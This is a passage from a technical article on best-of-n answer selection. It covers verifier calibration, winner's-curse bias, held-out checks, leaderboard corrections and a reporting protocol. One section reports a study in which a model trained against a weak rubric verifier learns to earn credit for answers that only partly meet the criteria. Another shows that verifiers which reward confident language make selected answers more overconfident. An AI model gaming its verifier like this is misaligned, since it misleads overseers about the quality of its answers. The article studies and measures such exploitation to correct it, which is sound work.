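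A better procedure can issue certificates more often. Balaji fixes the possible thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, starts with a set large enough that it could pass, then loosens the threshold step by step until a test fails. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 10% allowance. For the same targets, the share of samples that led to a certificate rose from 10% to 28%, and the average share of answers accepted rose from 5% to 16%. In a simulation with a moderately good verifier, the procedure issued a certificate in most samples once there were about 200 labelled problems, and accepted half of the answers at about 500.

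### Certificates under best-of-n

Balaji then applied certificates to selected answers. Two models each wrote 32 answers to new GSM8K problems. In each of 1,000 random splits of the problems, the standard procedure set a threshold using unselected answers to one half, and Balaji measured the error rate among accepted best-of-n winners on the other half. The last two columns show that error rate divided by the target, so a figure above 1 means the error rate exceeded the target.

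| Model | Verifier | Splits with a certificate | Error relative to target, n = 1 | Error relative to target, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Confidence | 9% | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Confidence | 3% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The target error rate for Qwen3-4B was about 10%, so in the worst case about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. But the measured error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all splits, because most splits had no accepted answers. A developer who looked only at that overall rate would have seen no problem.

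The size of these increases is uncertain, because a certificate in 5% of 1,000 splits means about 50 certificates, all from the same 243 problems. But three of the four pairs moved in the same direction. Qwen3.5-4B with the probe was the exception, plausibly because selection made it more accurate at every step up to n = 32, where only 12% of its winners were wrong, against a target of 16%.

Setting the threshold on selected answers restores the guarantee, because the labelled answers then come from the same process as the ones the system will accept. But at n = 32, the average share of winners accepted fell to 0.5% or less for three of the four pairs. For the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the share rose from 9% to 22%, because the winners as a group already met the target. The losses are probably large because selection removes most low-scoring answers. The wrong answers that remain also have high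 scores, so a threshold on the same score can barely separate them from the correct ones.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a target error rate of 5%. At n = 16, thresholds certified on single answers allowed too many errors in 44 of 67 pairings of a generator with a verifier, while thresholds certified on selected answers did so in none. At n = 32, the three StartLux verifiers had error rates of 7.6% to 10.1% with thresholds certified on single answers and 3.5% to 4.3% with thresholds certified on selected answers. With answers from a small model and n = 256, the rates were 7.8% to 12.9% and 3.3% to 3.7%, respectively.

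Both studies find that a threshold certified on single answers is unsafe under best-of-n. They differ on how well recertification works, perhaps because Balaji had few labels (74 and 122 problems) and fairly weak verifiers. On Qwen3-4B, the probe scored a right answer above a wrong one only 71% of the time. The 67 pairings exclude any in which the system accepted no answers. The comparison also gives error rates but not the share of answers accepted, so it does not show how many useful answers the stricter thresholds rejected.

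Recalibration on one task is not guaranteed to hold on another. Balaji applied thresholds certified on GSM8K to single answers from six other benchmarks. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 cases where it was easier.

### Scoring the candidates together

Policy-aware calibration adds information about the other candidates after the verifier has scored each one separately. A verifier could instead read all the candidates before scoring any of them. If its confidence in each candidate is accurate given the whole pool, picking the highest-scoring one does not distort that confidence, because the choice uses only information the verifier has already taken into account.

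Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built such a verifier for mathematics problems. It takes the internal representations that the answering model produced for each final answer and uses a single extra network layer to compare them within each candidate, across candidates with equivalent answers, and across the whole pool. The verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It then gives each candidate a probability of being right, which is the same for equivalent answers. Kim and colleagues trained it on 64 answers to each of 224 problems.

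With 64 candidates from a small reasoning model, the joint verifier selected a correct answer on 58.7% of problems from the AMC12 school competition, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scored candidates separately. With only four candidates, it had no clear advantage. A version with the same design that scored one candidate at a time did about as well as a simple probe or slightly worse, so the gain came from scoring the candidates together.

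Kim and colleagues report that, with 4, 16 and 64 candidates, the joint verifier was also better calibrated on the answers it selected than the separate verifiers were on theirs. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), over all candidates, selected or not. On AIME problems with 64 candidates, the score was 0.086 for the probe and 0.039 for the joint verifier.

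The Brier score also depends on how well a verifier distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so a lower score does not always mean better calibration. On MATH, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all candidates was 11.3 percentage points for the joint verifier with 16 candidates and 7.3 for the probe. The probe's figure varied a lot between training runs. A developer who uses a joint verifier should still compare its confidence with correctness labels for the selected answers. The method also needs the answering model's internal representations, which companies that sell access to a model usually do not provide.

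Kim and colleagues also use a version of the verifier to stop as soon as any unfinished attempt yields an answer above a confidence threshold. On MATH, this matched the best accuracy of the separate verifiers with less than half as many tokens. This stopping rule also selects an answer, so that answer's confidence needs to be calibrated on other answers that triggered a stop.

### Answers that state their own confidence

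A language model can also state in its answer how confident it is, and a verifier may prefer answers that sound sure. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that selection can then worsen calibration even if the verifier is "noiseless", which here means that it ranks answers exactly by their stated confidence, whether or not they are right.

In their setting, a system accepts an answer only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold, and every candidate has the same true chance of success, which is below the threshold. Suppose the true chance is 60%, the threshold is 80%, and the model's stated confidence is equally likely to be 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. Without selection, the average stated confidence of accepted answers is 85%. If the verifier picks the most confident of four candidates, the average rises to 87%, and with many candidates it approaches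 90%. The true chance is still 60%, so the overconfidence grows from 25 points toward 30.

The general result needs three further assumptions: verifier scores do not tie, some answers reach the threshold, and above the threshold a more confident answer never gets a lower verifier score. Selected answers that pass the threshold are then, on average, at least as miscalibrated as unselected ones that pass it. If the verifier ranks all answers strictly by stated confidence, the miscalibration never shrinks as n grows. Lovén and colleagues note that the result can fail without the third assumption, for example if the verifier gives its highest score to a rare answer with modest stated confidence.

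The proposition assumes that all candidates are equally likely to be right, so it does not apply to a verifier that picks out answers with a better chance of being right. It describes a verifier that responds to confident language, as Lovén and colleagues believe reward models trained on human preferences typically do. Where that is a risk, a developer can ignore the confidence stated in the answer and report a figure fitted to selected answers that have been labelled right or wrong.

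## Checking the winner with evidence the search did not use

Fitting confidence to labelled winners works because the labels come from outside the search. Outside evidence also helps in estimating how good a winner is. The winner's score is biased because the search used it to pick the winner, and a measurement the search did not use avoids that bias.

### Why a fresh measurement is unbiased

Best-of-n tends to pick a candidate whose score has a large positive error, but a new measurement of the winner has a new error. If the new error averages zero for every answer and is unrelated to the errors in the search, it also averages zero for winners, regardless of how many candidates the search compared.

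In the normal model with 16 candidates, where quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score averages 2.50 and its true quality 1.25. A fresh measurement of the winner with the same amount of noise averages 1.25, with a typical error of 1. Shrinking the original score also gives 1.25 on average, with a typical error of 0.71, but unlike the fresh measurement, it requires a correct prior. Averaging the two, with twice as much weight on the shrunken score, reduces the typical error to 0.58.

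Scoring the winner again with the same verifier does not meet the condition, because the systematic part of the error comes back.

Checking a single answer often gives only one verdict, right or wrong. To check a whole system (the generator, the verifier, n and the selection rule), the developer runs it on new questions and checks the winning answers. The share that are right estimates the accuracy users will see on similar questions.

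### What to hold back

| Evidence held back | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tests | Fewer tests for choosing the winner | Both halves have the same gaps |
| A second verifier | Running it, and not using it to select | It shares the first verifier's errors |
| Hand labels | Expert time | The sample is too small, or the graders make mistakes |

Splitting the tests between selection and checking makes the selection slightly worse. Suppose a model writes 16 programs whose true pass rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the developer has 100 tests. Ignoring errors that the programs share, the normal model predicts that the program with the best result on all 100 tests scores 72.4% and has a true pass rate of 66.3%. If the developer selects with only 50 tests, the winner's true pass rate averages 65.2%, and the other 50 tests estimate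 it without bias. The split lowers the winner's average true pass rate by 1.1 points and removes an overstatement of 6.1 points. The estimate has a standard error of 6.7 points for one program, but only about 0.5 points when averaged over 200 such questions.

Splitting the tests into two halves cannot reveal a gap in the whole collection. If none of the 100 tests contains a decimal number, a program that mishandles decimals can pass both halves.

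Hand labels can catch such faults, and their precision depends on how many there are. If a share p of the winners are right, the standard error from N labels is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 70% accuracy:

| Labelled winners | Standard error | Range that contains the result 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.7 points | 59% to 81% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 64% to 76% |
| 600 | 1.9 points | 66% to 74% |
| 2,400 | 0.9 points | 68% to 72% |

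Halving the sampling error takes four times as many labels. If the system's average stated confidence is 80% but only 70% of 64 winners are correct, the gap could still be due to chance, whereas the same gap across 600 winners could not.

Careless labeling shifts the estimate as well as adding noise. If graders mislabel 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, a true accuracy of 70% looks like 66%. Graders should also not see the verifier's score, because it could influence them.

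### When the second verifier shares the first one's errors

A second verifier is much cheaper than experts, but its errors may be correlated with the first verifier's. In the normal model, suppose the two verifiers' errors are the same size and have a correlation of ρ. The second verifier then overrates the winner by ρ times as much as the first. With 16 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the winner's score averages 2.50 from the first verifier and 1.87 from the second. A developer who trusts the second score will think the first overstated the winner's quality by 0.63, when the overstatement is 1.25. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among three frontier judges. If the judges' scores behaved like their verdicts, more than half of the overstatement would remain in the score from another judge of that kind.

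The best-documented case of this failure is the use of algorithms in some countries to decide which city each refugee should settle in. The algorithm predicts from past records how likely each person is to find work in each city, then looks for the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Published studies estimate that this raises employment by 22% to 75%, but they calculated the gain with the same kind of predictive model.

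Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a version of one of these studies in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The published method still gave an estimated gain of about 60%, and a more elaborate method that resampled the data also gave a large, stable estimate. The simulation does not show that the real programmes failed, and one of the original teams has since produced estimates that do not rely on a predictive model.

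Researchers often evaluate a policy with the model that they used to choose it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy and reported the improvement. All but two judged the policy with a predictive model, and 35 used the same model used to choose it.

Training a separate model on separate data may not reveal the first model's error. In a simplified example from the paper, an outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment, peaks just before the maximum size, and then drops to zero. Suppose the outcome is 1 at its peak, at size 0.98, and 0 at size 1. A straight line from the origin, fitted to unlimited data, has a slope of 0.99 and a typical error of only 0.08. The optimizer chooses size 1, where the line predicts 0.99 but the true outcome is 0. A second line fitted the same way to different data has the same slope,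 so it also predicts 0.99.

More flexible models have a related weakness. To avoid fitting noise, they pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce, and a model trained on the other half of the data does the same. Similarly, splitting preference data between two reward models makes their random errors independent, but both can still overrate the same unusual answers.

### Correcting a second verifier with a few labels

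Bastani and colleagues recommend relying on real outcomes instead. If officials assigned refugees to ten cities at random, about a tenth of the refugees in a held-out group will happen to have gone to the city the new policy would have picked. The average employment of those refugees is an unbiased estimate of the policy's result. When the cities were not equally likely, inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people whose assignment was less likely. The method discards most of the data, so the estimate is noisy.

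A refinement called augmented inverse probability weighting adds a model's predictions for everyone and uses the real outcomes to correct the predictions' average error. This way, a bad model makes the estimate noisier but cannot bias it.

A small random sample of expert labels can correct a verifier's pass rate in the same way. Suppose a second verifier passes 78% of 600 winners, and experts label 64 of them, picked at random. Among those 64, the share that are right is 8 points lower than the share the verifier passes, so the corrected estimate is 70%. If the verifier wrongly passes 9% of all winners and wrongly fails 1%, the standard error is about 4.1 points, compared with 5.7 for the 64 labels alone. Doubling the number of labels would reduce the error by about as much. The sample must be random, because labelling only the doubtful-looking winners would bring the bias back.

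### A panel of stronger judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of stronger verifiers to measure exploitation in training rather than in best-of-n. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. One verifier decided during training which criteria an answer met. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers afterwards and had no influence on the training.

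Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. The measure is conservative because it requires a unanimous rejection.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
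| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A separate medical benchmark supported the panel's view. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked on that benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both verifiers gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required statement without making it, or were only loosely on topic. This suggests that a stronger verifier may reduce shared errors without removing them.

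The panel also used the same rubric as the training verifier. Even when the model was trained with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete by the rubric's criteria but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A second verifier should therefore differ from the first in its instructions as well as its underlying model.

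A developer could adapt the measure to best-of-n by taking answers that the main verifier rates highly and comparing how often a panel rejects single answers with how often it rejects winners at the chosen n. A higher rejection rate among the winners would suggest that selection favors answers the verifier has overrated.

### How reuse wears out a held-out set

A held-out set gives unbiased estimates only for choices that its results did not influence. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system, all truly 70% accurate, on the same 600 held-out questions and picks the one with the highest score. This is best-of-20 selection with the held-out set as the verifier. If the errors in the 20 scores are independent, the best version will appear to be about 73.5% accurate. Using the same questions for every version correlates the errors, which makes the overstatement smaller, as it did for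 the choice of n, but does not remove it.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured this effect for prompts. With 100 candidate prompts and 100 questions, the top-scoring prompt's measured accuracy exceeded its true accuracy by as much as 8.8 percentage points. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions.

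The same thing happens when a developer reads the failures on the held-out set and rewrites the judge's instructions by hand to fix them. To guard against this, the developer can keep one held-out set for repeated checks during development, treating its results as optimistic, and a sealed set for the final measurement.

### Splitting can err in the other direction

A held-out half of the data measures the winner chosen using the other half. If the finished system will choose using all the data, the measured winner is slightly worse than the one the system will choose. In the example with 100 tests, the held-out half would understate the final program's pass rate by 1.1 points.

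The gap can be much larger. In *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, Bae (2026) studied neural networks that propose many delivery-style routes and keep the shortest. Bae asked how much closer the networks would get to the best known routes if hard problems received more samples and easy ones fewer. For one set-up, Bae could calculate the true improvement exactly.

| Method of estimation | POMO | Attention Model | Sym-NCO |
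|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and evaluate on the same noisy curves | 2.23% | 2.57% | 2.21% |
| Choose on one half, evaluate on the other | 0.49% | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| True improvement | 1.57% | 1.12% | 1.19% |

Splitting understated the improvement by a factor of three to seven, because the best division of samples for half of the routes was not the best one for all of them. An earlier version of the work had reported no improvement, based on such splits. Bae solved this by averaging over every possible group of samples, as in the earlier method for plotting quality against n. This removes the noise from random orderings, but a small upward bias remains when the samples are themselves a random draw.

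### A correction for leaderboards

Statistical corrections try to remove selection bias while still using all the data to choose the winner. A public leaderboard is convenient for testing them because it resembles best-of-n, with whole systems as the candidates and a set of tasks as the verifier.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the leader's score by replaying the competition on random selections of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 systems and 500 tasks, the method works as follows:

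1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank the systems on them.
2. Record how far the new leader's score on these tasks exceeds its score on all 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the results, and multiply by √(268/500), since scores based on 500 tasks contain less noise.
4. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when the top systems are nearly equal. Using a full-sized draw means treating the gaps between them as real, although they may be due to luck. In smaller draws, noise can more easily change which system scores higher.

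The correction lowered the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the systems on one half, and compared the top system's score on that half with its score on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.96 points to 0.18. Across all 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 points to 0.73. It did worst on a set of only 50 tasks, where it reduced an overstatement of 7.8 points to 3.2.

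They also simulated 100 leaderboards with known true accuracies, so splitting can be compared directly with other methods. In this comparison, splitting averages the overstatement from 200 random splits and rescales it to the full number of tasks.

| Correction of the leader's score | Average overstatement left | Typical error for one leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
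| Empirical Bayes shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Replay with as many tasks as the original | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Replay with fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Splitting removed the most bias but added more noise, so replaying with fewer tasks gave estimates slightly closer to the true value on an individual leaderboard. The differences in the last column are small because most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise, which no correction can remove.

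The method assumes that the tasks are independent random draws and that the set of systems is fixed. Its theory treats close competitors as exactly equal, and the method can overcorrect when one system is clearly ahead. It does not address systems tuned to the benchmark, tasks that leaked into training data, or errors by the judge.

Corrections also have to account for similarity between candidates. By two estimates in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. A correction that treated all of them as independent subtracted so much that it gave a worse estimate than the uncorrected score. Replaying the ranking on whole tasks avoids this problem because it preserves the similarities between systems.

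### SIREN and the Optimizer's Information Criterion

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes SIREN, a method for systems that search for better prompts or programs. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a separate pool of questions. SIREN randomly splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for every candidate and the other half to measure the weighted average of their accuracies. It then averages the ten results and estimates their uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions.

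The weights vary smoothly with the scores because intervals around an all-or-nothing choice are unreliable when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time with an all-or-nothing choice, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

At the setting used in the main experiments, SIREN's smooth weights also bring its result close to the shortlist's average accuracy, because a candidate with 80% accuracy gets only 1.22 times the weight of one with 60%. A developer who deploys only the best candidate needs that candidate's accuracy instead. The winner's ordinary score looked 1.0 to 3.1 points too high when measured against such an average. When the paper compared each figure with its own target on fresh data, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Keeping the search questions out of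 the evaluation pool had probably already removed most of the bias. SIREN's guarantees assume that separate pool, a fixed shortlist and independent questions.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, avoid splitting altogether for decisions that depend smoothly on the data, such as how much to invest in each of 40 assets. Their formula estimates how far each data point has pulled the decision in its own favour:

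corrected cost = average cost in the data − (1/n) × average of (slope × influence).

Here n is the number of data points. A point's influence is how strongly it shifts the decision, and the slope is how much such a shift changes the cost at that point.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a quantity by averaging 25 past values that have a variance of 100. The average squared error is about 96 on those values, because the forecast was fitted to them, and 104 on new ones. The slope times the influence averages about −200, so the formula adds 200/25, or 8, to the 96 and gives the correct error of 104.

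Leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeats the optimization once for each data point, gives similar results but takes much more computation. Splitting the data into five parts requires only five optimizations, but the resulting estimates are too pessimistic because each optimization uses less data. In the 40-asset example, the formula gave the best setting of a caution parameter with 100 data points.

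The formula assumes independent data, a known decision rule, and an expected cost that curves around its minimum. It does not fit ordinary best-of-n, because a tiny change in the scores can replace one answer with a completely different one. Iyengar and colleagues handle a similar difficulty in linear problems by smoothing the objective first. The formula would better suit continuous parameters, such as the weights in a combination of verifiers.

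All three methods correct for luck in which data the developer happened to collect, but not for systematic errors in the scores.

### Measuring a winner and choosing a better one

A held-out check measures how good the winner is but does not change which answer the user receives. Suppose 60% of a system's winners are right, and a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The check fails 35% of the winners, but if the developer only records the result, users still receive right answers 60% of the time.

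If the program instead replaces each failed winner with the runner-up, and the runner-up is right in half of those cases, accuracy rises to 74.5%. Only about 9% of the failed winners were right, so replacement helps if the runner-up is right more often than that. If there is no good alternative, the program can decline to answer.

Once the program replaces winners in this way, the check is part of the selection rule, so the developer needs other evidence to measure the new system. If the program keeps trying candidates until one passes, it is filtering, and the check's false positives limit the program's accuracy.

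Questions reserved for checking a winner also can't be used to select it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, questions the search had not used improved the estimate of a run's gain, but reserving half of the selection questions to confirm each winner did not improve the runs.

### A protocol

1. Before the search begins, set aside a sealed set of questions, and decide how many labels the required precision takes.
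2. Develop the system on other questions, and keep a count of the versions tried.
3. Fix the generator, the verifier, n, the selection rule and what happens when an answer fails a check.
4. Run the complete system once on the sealed questions, and save each winner and its score.
5. Label the winners without showing the graders the scores. If there are too many to label, label a random sample and use it to correct a second verifier's verdicts.
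6. Calculate the accuracy and its standard error, and compare the accuracy with the average winning score.
7. If the results lead to any change in the system, move the sealed questions to the development set and collect new ones for the next measurement.

A report on the result could look like this invented example:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates, n | 16 |
| Selection rule | Highest score from one language-model judge, ties broken at random |
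| Versions tried during development | 12 |
| Average winning score | 0.83 |
| Held-out result | 70% of 600 winners right |
| Uncertainty | Standard error 1.9 points, 95% interval 66% to 74% |
| Overstatement | 13 points |
| Source of the labels | Two experts who did not see the scores |
| Earlier uses of the held-out questions | None |
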